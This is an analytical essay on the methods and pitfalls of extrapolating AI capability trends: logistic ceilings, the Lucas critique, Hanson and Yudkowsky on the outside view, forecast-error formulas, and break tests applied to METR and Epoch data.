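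The change also matters for forecasts in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the researchers think faster with each new chip, but doubling a chip's transistors at the same clock speed is more like doubling the number of researchers. If some of them duplicate each other's work, the feedback is weaker than in his scenario, even if Moore's law continues at the same pace.

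### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

It is hard to estimate a trend's ceiling by fitting an S-curve before the trend has bent. On a logistic curve, growth falls below its early rate in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the quantity is now at 5, growth is 5% below its early rate with a ceiling of 100, and 0.5% below it with a ceiling of 1,000. For an early growth rate of 10% a year, the current rates would be 9.5% and 9.95%. Few measures of technology are precise enough to distinguish these rates. If the quantity doubles every year at its early rate, its later values will differ greatly depending on which ceiling is correct.

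| | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After 3 years | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| After 5 years | 63 | 139 | 160 |
| After 8 years | 93 | 563 | 1,280 |

Estimates of the ceiling become more accurate as more of the curve becomes visible. If growth has slowed by a fraction $s$, the ceiling is the current level divided by $s$. If the true ceiling is 100 and a forecaster can measure $s$ to within three percentage points, the estimate would fall between 63 and 250 at a level of 5, and between 94 and 106 at a level of 50. If the true ceiling were 1,000 and the current level 5, the forecaster couldn't tell that there was a ceiling.

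In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis generated logistic data, added random errors, and fitted curves to stretches of different lengths. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve, with errors of no more than 10% per point, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. The uncertainty grows quickly if the stretch is shorter or the data are noisier.

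The rule is awkward to use, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. It also assumes that the process is logistic. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic to the US population from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million. The last census in their data counted 92 million people, so by their own estimate the data covered nearly half the curve. The population passed their ceiling in the 1960s and is now about 340 million. More precise censuses would hardly have helped, because the conditions that set the supposed ceiling changed.

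### New technologies on top of old ones

Computing has often kept improving after a particular technology reached its limits. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (William Nordhaus, 2007) compares the performance of manual calculation, mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors on a common scale. Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did it by hand, depending on the standard used. That is 41 to 46 doublings, far more than any one of these technologies could have delivered.

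Nordhaus also found that progress in computing became much faster around the Second World War. A forecaster in 1940 who fitted an S-curve to mechanical calculators might have predicted their ceiling correctly while badly underestimating later progress in computing. Extending the slow prewar trend would also have underestimated it.

A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. If each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and new ones take over at regular intervals, the total follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. If the intervals get shorter, the line bends upward. The combined trend depends on how often people find a replacement and how much better it is, and a curve fitted to the current technology contains no information about either.

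This history is a good reason not to treat one technology's limits as the limits of a whole field. It is weaker evidence that a replacement will always arrive, because people remember and chart the fields where a replacement did arrive. Commercial aircraft have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, although engineers know how to build faster ones.

### A multi-logistic fit to AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of successive S-curves to AI. They fit a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems built between 1950 and 2023:

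$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each wave has a ceiling $a_i$, a midpoint $m_i$ and a width $w_i$. The first two waves level off at about 15 and 63 systems. The third, which the researchers identify with deep learning, has a ceiling of 1,665 and a midpoint in mid-2024. They conclude that this wave will flatten between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

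The ceiling has the problem that Debecker and Modis described, because the data end before the fitted midpoint, when the third wave had reached about 42% of its supposed limit. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two, so we can check how stable the ceiling is. The next table uses their published parameters and omits the small constant $a_0$, which they don't report.

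| Series | Fitted number in 2023 | Final ceiling, all waves | Midpoint of the latest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 261 | 346 | 2017 |
| Industry | 331 | 620 | 2022 |
| Collaborations | 175 | 289 | 2021 |
| Sum of the three | 768 | 1,255 | – |
| All systems, fitted directly | 771 | 1,743 | 2024 |

The three parts add up to almost exactly the total in 2023, but the total's ceiling is 39% higher than the sum of their ceilings. The total also has a later midpoint than any of its parts. The researchers therefore got two quite different limits from the same history, depending on whether they fitted the parts or the whole.

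The choice of formula is just as uncertain. Jin and colleagues compared their multi-logistic model with several others on a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. For the total number of systems, their model scored 168.6 and a log-periodic power law, which financial researchers use to describe bubbles that build towards a critical date, scored 168.9. The multi-logistic model had smaller percentage errors and a clear lead on the academic data, and both easily beat a plain exponential. But a near-tie between a curve that levels off and one that heads for a critical date is poor grounds for ruling out a singularity.

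Even a correct ceiling on this chart would be little guide to what AI can do. The chart counts weak and strong systems equally, and the count could level off because a few companies were building fewer but larger models. Jin and colleagues got a similar midpoint, in late 2024, from the number of AI papers posted online, which measures how much researchers write. METR's time horizon, which is meant to measure ability, has grown faster since 2023 than over its whole record.

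Jin and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to the number of internet users. That ceiling is much easier to believe, because there can't be more users than people. No similar limit supports their forecast that the number of notable AI systems will level off at 1,743. That forecast also assumes that no fundamental innovation arrives, yet the researchers say that new breakthroughs started the earlier waves before the previous ones had ended.

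## Trusting the trend or modelling its causes

Von Foerster's formula beat the demographers' projections for more than a decade without using data on births, and then failed because people had fewer children. A forecaster with a long, smooth record can extend the curve or try to model its causes. Macroeconomists faced this choice in the 1970s, when a well-known curve stopped working after policymakers began to rely on it.

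### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

The Phillips curve describes a tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. It fitted the United States well in the 1960s, when unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 and inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. By 1975, however, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%.

The economist Robert Lucas explained the problem in 1976. As Yudkowsky summarises it, the original data came from years when the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped, to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted.

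A standard textbook equation shows how this happens:

$$\pi_t = \pi^e_t + a\,(u^* - u_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, $u$ unemployment, and $u^*$ the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations. Suppose $a$ is 1, $u^*$ is 5%, and people expect 2% inflation because the central bank has long kept inflation close to 2%. A plot of inflation against unemployment will then fit the straight line $\pi = 7 - u$ well, which predicts 3% inflation at 4% unemployment. But if the bank holds unemployment at 4%, and people start to expect the previous year's inflation, inflation is 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 7% in the fifth. More data from the old policy would not have revealed this rise, because expected inflation did not change under that policy.

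Lucas's remedy was to model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Such things are hard to identify, so a deeper model can break for the same reason as the curve it replaced. In the example, the rule that people expect last year's inflation is itself only an observed habit, and they might drop it once they understood the bank's new policy.

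### Engineers instead of calendar years

Yudkowsky applies the same critique to computing when he argues that faster engineers would speed up Moore's law. He wants to replace the curve over calendar time with a model of engineers, their knowledge and the difficulty of the work.

Chess programs show what such a model might look like. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, so the later program was far better with about a fifth of the computing speed. A chart of ratings by year combines gains from hardware with gains from software. Yudkowsky suggests modelling the programs' improvement as a function of computing power and the total time people have spent on the algorithms. A forecaster could then ask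 what would happen if one of these kept growing and the other stopped.

He also lists records of growth that follow very different curves. Human intelligence evolved without each step taking ten times as long as the last, while exponentially growing investment in science may have produced only steady progress. He argues that all of these records are true at once, so they are not competing precedents for AI. A good causal model would have to reproduce every one, and he left building that model as an open problem.

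Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that transistors are easy to count, while difficulty and knowledge are hard to measure. There was no good way to measure them in 2013. Bloom and colleagues have since partly addressed the problem by estimating research effort, although their result depends heavily on whom they count as a researcher.

### Hanson's case for tested ideas

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about rapid self-improvement in late 2008. Hanson argued that new mechanisms and abstractions are very easy to invent, but that it is hard to show they give insight we couldn't easily get otherwise. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He wanted people to show the value of new abstractions first on familiar subjects with plenty of data.

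Hanson tested the idea of tools that help to build better tools against a historical case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers in this way, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could pull far ahead by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team seemed like one that should have. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a team's output feeds back into its own abilities, which a better mouse hardly changes. One case can't settle the matter, but its outcome is known, and Hanson was asking for evidence of that kind.

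Hanson also relied on the *outside view*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's term for predicting how something will go from how similar cases went. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be too optimistic, and more so when they picture the details. They do better if they recall when they finished last year. Similarly, people planning a project often predict its completion less accurately than outsiders who know only how similar projects went. Hanson expected AI forecasters to make the same mistake, and to defend it by explaining why their case was special.

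### World output as a sequence of exponential modes

Hanson's own outside view came from economic history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted world output over two million years with a small number of exponentials added together:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i\, e^{g_i t}, \qquad \frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of output that comes from mode $i$. A new mode starts out tiny and has almost no effect on total growth. As its share rises, the growth rate climbs to the new mode's rate and stays there. Growth can therefore speed up enormously without heading for infinity, as it does in Roodman's model.

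Hanson prefers to call the modes hunting, farming and industry. He also fitted a version with a constant elasticity of substitution, which suggested that industry complemented farming and that the industrial revolution was the smoother of the two transitions. An earlier version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), explains that the data come from a series by the economist Brad De Long, who used population estimates to extend ordinary output figures into the past, so the early part of the curve is only as reliable as guesses about prehistoric population.

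Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The prediction follows from these two regularities. Output was doubling about every 15 years, and a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to 55 days. Growing a few hundredfold takes eight or nine doublings, so the industrial mode should last roughly 120 to 135 years. Hanson (1998) says in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of the work, that this mode had already lasted about a century.

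The prediction changed between versions:

| Version | When a new mode might appear | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 announcement | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| December 2000 paper | Within a century | Days, not years |
| 2008 blog post | Perhaps overdue already | A week to a month |

Four years is about 200 times as long as a week, so the pattern leaves a lot of room for judgement. Such a wide range is unsurprising, because three modes give only two ratios between successive growth rates. Hanson says the history "weakly suggests" the result. World output has shown no such jump so far, but the first two windows run until about 2048 and 2100.

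Economists also disagree about the shape of growth within a single mode. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, with larger steps after about 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern and find that professional forecasts are consistent with it. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points in the first year, after 50 years it reaches 200 under additive growth and 269 under exponential growth. Productivity is narrower than total output, so this doesn't refute Hanson's fit, but someone who trusts the historical trend still has to decide whether it is additive or exponential.

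### Which past cases count?

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view mainly because its users get different answers. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence with the recent history of Moore's law and expected the old doubling time to continue. Hanson compared it with farming and industry and expected a huge acceleration. An online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called Hanson's list of transitions "the wrong list" because he thought farming set too low a standard.

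He accepts that the outside view works for Christmas shopping and software projects, where the next case is much like earlier ones. He expects it to work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differed from each other, and he takes disagreement over the right comparison as a sign that this has happened.

Hanson could make a similar complaint about causal models. A modeller who is free to choose the difficulty curve can fit any history of research effort to Moore's law, and changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its first milestone by two decades. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that a lot can go wrong. He argues that people who disagree about causes can at least examine each proposed cause and look for evidence, whereas he doesn't know what to do when two people pick different reference classes.

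I think that is right as far as it goes, but it makes the two methods look further apart than they are.

Choosing a reference class already requires a causal judgement about which similarities matter. Hanson's choice of farming and industry assumes that AI will affect growth through the same sort of process as they did.

Hanson also builds causal models. In his main one, companies turn computers directly into skilled workers by copying software emulations of human brains. He preferred this case because a great deal is known about how human minds work. Yudkowsky objected that the model counts only the number of minds and ignores faster, larger or better-designed ones, which should all raise growth. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible, and that every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky's objection still matters if all the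 omissions affect growth in the same direction, but they may not, because slow experiments and scarce chips would lower it.

### How well trend forecasts have done

The best evidence for trusting trends comes from technology costs. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk with drift, cost changes each year by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$. Every shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost, not from the old trend line. Fitting an ordinary trend line instead assumes that costs which stray from the line will return to it.

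The forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes. If the shocks have standard deviation $K$, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster because the same error repeats every year. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of $K$.

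| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 changes | From 16 changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of past costs, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With a carry-over of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon, and the distribution of errors also had the predicted shape.

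They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gives only about 0.25, which their tests reject. Still, adjusting one number would not usually be enough to match the errors at 20 horizons and their whole distribution. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison, as expected if each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable.

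The sample favours trends because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement over their full records. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster working partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. But experts did badly on nuclear power too, underestimating its cost in the US by about a factor of three for decades.

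Solar power suggests that a trend in cost may be safer to extend than a trend in production. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels and also extended the growth of solar energy, which put solar at 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They cautioned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the extended trend was much too fast, and the agency's scenario will probably prove too slow.

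#### When experience grows at a new rate

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* applies the same approach to Wright's law, using 51 technologies. Its forecasts were only slightly better than forecasts from the date alone, even though they took future production as known. For solar panels, the two methods implied almost identical price falls of about 12% a year.

The error formula is more useful here, because it allows production to change pace:

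$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + s^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the yearly shocks, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and $s$ measures how much the past rate varied. Suppose past growth was steady ($s = 0$) and a forecaster uses 20 yearly changes to forecast ten years ahead. The bracket is 15 if cumulative production keeps growing at its old rate and 90 if it grows four times as fast, so the typical error is about 2.4 times as large in the second case. If past growth had been irregular, with $s$ equal to $r_p$, the bracket would be 50 instead of 90, because uneven growth makes the slope easier to estimate.

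The formula applies to a change of pace only if Wright's law still holds with the same exponent. It also implies that a slowdown in production makes forecasts more precise, which would be hard to believe if the slowdown had also changed how companies do research. The researchers say nobody has established that production causes costs to fall.

#### Simple and complex methods

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) looked beyond technology and found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. None of the papers showed that, on balance, complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average. Wharton Magazine describes one study in which the complex method was multiple regression, probably the most common way to forecast with a causal model.

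They call a method simple if the people making decisions can easily understand it and the relationships in it. A causal model with two or three measured inputs could qualify, so the review is a better argument against the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model than against modelling causes at all. In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) respond to a related proposal that forecasters should always be conservative. They like the main ideas but warn against applying the rule automatically, because no single method of extrapolation suits every problem. Complex methods have also done better since then. The winner of the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 data series, combined a standard statistical method with a neural network.

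### What the track record covers

Nearly all these forecasts cover periods when people kept doing the work in broadly the same way. Farmer and Lafond's data do include some abrupt changes of trend, and the measured errors reflect them, so a forecaster can expect ordinary disruptions to be no worse than those in the sample. But none of the 53 records includes a change as large as machines replacing the researchers.

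For example, in their 38 years of transistor data, the natural logarithm of cost fell about 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. Their method predicts a 148-fold fall over the next ten years, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. If AI doubled the rate of progress for those ten years, cost would fall 22,000-fold. The formula gives that outcome a chance of less than one in 10,000. This is not evidence against AI speeding up chip research, because the formula accounts only for shocks of the size seen when human engineers were doing the research.

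The record is therefore good evidence for extending a cost trend within one stage, and it gives a reasonable estimate of the error. It is much weaker evidence for extending the trend into a stage where the researchers or their resources have changed. But if trends failed in such a stage, that would not show that any particular causal model is correct.

### What a causal model has to do

Modelling the causes of a trend first requires measuring the inputs separately from the result. A difficulty curve calculated from the trend will always reproduce it, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

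The model's builders should also fix its parameters in advance, forecast data they did not use to build it, and compare its errors with those of a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond offer their method as this kind of benchmark. When growth is steady, a causal model can reasonably be expected to match the benchmark at best, as Wright's law nearly matched Moore's. It has to be more accurate for periods when the inputs changed pace, because the two approaches make clearly different predictions only in those periods.

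Yudkowsky asks each side to state its assumptions about growth formally enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out. This would meet much of Hanson's objection, since an idea that has passed such a test on chess programs or chip factories is no longer untested. Many versions of a model would probably still fit the evidence, so a forecaster should report the results of all of them, including any disagreement about whether progress speeds up, instead of choosing one set of parameters and giving a date.

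## Tests of whether a transfer is valid

Extending METR's time horizon trend by one year gives a forecast of 19, 37 or 93 hours, depending on which models are included in the fit. The doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which re-estimated the trend on a larger set of tasks. Each forecast starts from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

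| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year later, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 37 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 93 |

Some of this spread may come from a real change in pace, and some from the choice of models and tasks. Six tests help separate the two and judge whether any of the lines could apply to a stage with different research conditions.

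### Did the inputs vary independently?

Before crediting growth to one cause, a forecaster should check that the possible causes did not all rise together. The simplest check is to correlate the logarithm of each research input with the date and with the other inputs. If the correlation between an input and the date is $\rho$, then for separating their effects $n$ observations are worth only about

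$$n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

observations in which the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.974, as in Erdil and colleagues' US data, 67 years are worth 3.4 observations.

METR's trend does badly on this test because compute rose steadily with the date in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. If compute and date had a correlation of 0.99, 17 models would provide only as much information for separating their effects as a third of one observation would if the two were uncorrelated. The comparison of models within a family varied only training compute.

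Passing the test shows that the data can separate the effects over the range in which the inputs varied. The result can still mislead if progress caused the input to vary. AI companies raise more money after a successful model, so a surge in spending may partly result from progress. Wartime orders for aircraft largely avoided this problem.

### Does the model predict across a known change?

In this test, the forecaster picks a past date when an input's growth rate changed, fits the model only to earlier data, and then feeds in the inputs recorded afterwards. The model passes if it predicts the later results better than a plain trend does.

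The growth rate has to change enough for the two predictions to differ measurably. Suppose Wright's law holds with an exponent of 0.5, and growth in cumulative production rises from 20% to 25% a year for three years. The costs predicted by Wright's law and by the calendar trend then differ by only about 6%, which ordinary yearly shocks could easily hide.

The forecaster also has to count the models that failed the test. If each of 20 useless models has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Testing many models is a particular problem when the modeller already knows what happened. Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts and recommend systematically comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes.

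We can check one forecast from METR's original trend, a doubling time of about seven months published in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks, so the trend implied 157 minutes nine months later. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. On the old tasks, the trend implied 147 minutes and METR measured 289, with a wider interval from 110 to 1,268. The forecast narrowly fails on the new tasks and passes on the old ones, but the starting value is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

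The forecast looked worse in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher who now works at METR, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly reached at least 16 hours well before then.

Even clearly passing a backtest would only show that the model still worked after the change it was tested on. Von Foerster's population formula kept passing for about 15 years, because people had not yet started having fewer children. Cunningham and colleagues' two formulas for AI capability would do equally well in any backtest on data from before algorithmic progress outpaced growth in computation. A backtest covers only the levels of difficulty that researchers have already reached, with roughly the mix of people and machines they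 used to get there, and both may change in the next stage.

### Is there a structural break?

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a fitted relation change. When the forecaster knows the date in advance, the standard check is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and calculates

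$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums around the separate lines, $k$ is the number of parameters in each line, and $n$ is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, but a large $F$ means the improvement is greater than chance would usually produce.

The date of the break has to come from outside the data, such as from the release of a new kind of model. A forecaster who picks the most suspicious date from the chart and tests it will find breaks far too often. In 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for unknown dates that tries every permitted combination, keeps the one with the smallest squared errors, and raises the threshold to allow for the search. With one changing parameter and plenty of data, the usual 5% threshold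 for $F$ is about 3.8 if the date is known, but nearly 9 if the forecaster has searched the middle 70% of the record.

Both tests need enough data on each side of the break. They can also indicate a sudden break when growth accelerated smoothly, because two straight segments fit a gentle curve better than one does. METR's table gives the slopes of three overlapping periods, so it is not a break test.

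#### Did the horizon really speed up in 2024?

The choice of period explains part of the difference. From GPT-2 in November 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every six months. On the new tasks, it then rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes by November 2023, and climbed to 320 minutes by November 2025. The doubling time is 151 days counting from March 2023 and 116 days counting from November 2023. The starting horizons are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference between these doubling times comes from leaving out the eight-month pause.

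But the pause doesn't explain everything. If the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days from March 2023, it would have been just under two hours in November 2025, about a third of what METR measured.

The new tasks also made the trend steeper. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. On the old tasks, the horizon had doubled 3.4 times a year since 2024, compared with 1.9 times a year over the whole record. On the new tasks, the recent rate is 4.1, so about two thirds of the apparent acceleration had already appeared on the old tasks. The remaining third can't be attributed to the new tasks alone, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

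METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days for the old full record. These intervals account for the chance selection of tasks but not for the choice of starting date, and METR gives no interval for the period since 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on only six data points.

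A few tasks can also have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. The January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods.

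#### The correction of March 2026

METR also found a mistake in its own statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalized steep success curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

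The mistake raised the end of the trend and lowered the beginning, so it slightly exaggerated the acceleration. At a doubling time of 88.6 days, the horizon doubles about six times in 18 months. Lowering the final value by 20% removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 94 days.

Errors in the task lengths probably also make the doubling time look too short. The longest time estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%. Lowering those horizons by a further 30% would lengthen the doubling time to about 102 days. The evidence therefore favours a real acceleration, but a doubling time of 89 days is near the fast end of what the data support.

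### Epoch's acceleration in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it offers a partly separate check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected line segments to those records, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest total squared error.

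The bent line fitted best with its bend at 8 April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 17 points, the bent line scored better than the straight one about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the score penalised extra parameters.

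Epoch's published scores for the two fits imply that adding the bend reduced the squared errors by about 42%. If someone had chosen April 2024 as the date of the bend in advance, an ordinary test for a change of slope would give $F \approx 10$, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Counting the date as another fitted parameter raises that probability to about 3%. Both percentages are probably too low, because the test assumes independent errors, but each point is a record and therefore has to be higher than the last.

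#### Eight curves instead of two

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a line with a bend only to a straight line, so it could not rule out a gradual acceleration. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to early data and predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. They mainly compared prediction errors over the following six months.

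Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three measures (the capabilities index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics problems). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysis can't establish a precise growth rate.

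The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so they are weak evidence of faster progress in other kinds of work.

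### A break without a cause

The dates only partly support reasoning models as an explanation for the 2024 break. The first reasoning model in Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, after the interval estimated for the break's date. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, which fits the explanation better.

The mismatch could be a result of the method. Epoch's two segments had to meet, so they could not show a sudden jump. Suppose reasoning models raised the index by $J$ points on arrival and also increased its slope from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If we extend the two lines, they cross

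$$\frac{J}{15.5 - 8.3} \approx \frac{J}{7.2} \text{ years}$$

before the jump. A jump of about three points is enough to move the crossing from September back to April. The estimated date therefore can't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

It can't confirm them either. Over the same months, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and let models use more computation to answer each question. Any of these changes could have caused the break, and a test based only on scores and dates can't distinguish between them.

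The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of scores on Epoch's index, and that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what models can do. A shared flaw in the measurements could therefore produce the same bend in two indices. Epoch's index and METR's horizon also cover similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real break than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

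AI's help with research seems unlikely to have caused the 2024 break. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools sped up researchers' work. The estimate of when the tools became useful rests on anecdotes, but an error in it probably wouldn't account for a gap that large. Popst suggests that companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which would make the acceleration temporary. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold before it equals the whole original budget. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

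A higher growth rate could come from more research input or from a new method that makes the next improvements easier. Extrapolating from the higher rate requires knowing which of these caused it and whether that cause will last.

### How far beyond the data does the forecast reach?

The reach of a forecast is the number of doublings between the last reliable measurement and the target:

$$n = \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{last measurement}}$$

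METR's record of time horizons from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 covers about 13 doublings. The one-year forecasts add 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings. A time horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 5 doublings away. A horizon of 125 years of work, one threshold forecasters have used for automated coding, is 15.5 doublings away, which is more than the entire record covers.

Errors have less time to build up in a short extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates how fast these errors grow, as long as the causes of progress stay the same. But Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings of the horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty. Even a forecast of a single doubling can fail if AI takes over the research in the meantime.

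All three one-year forecasts are also above 16 hours, the most METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so the forecasts of 37 and 93 hours are about tasks longer than any METR had used.

### How far apart are forecasts that fit equally well?

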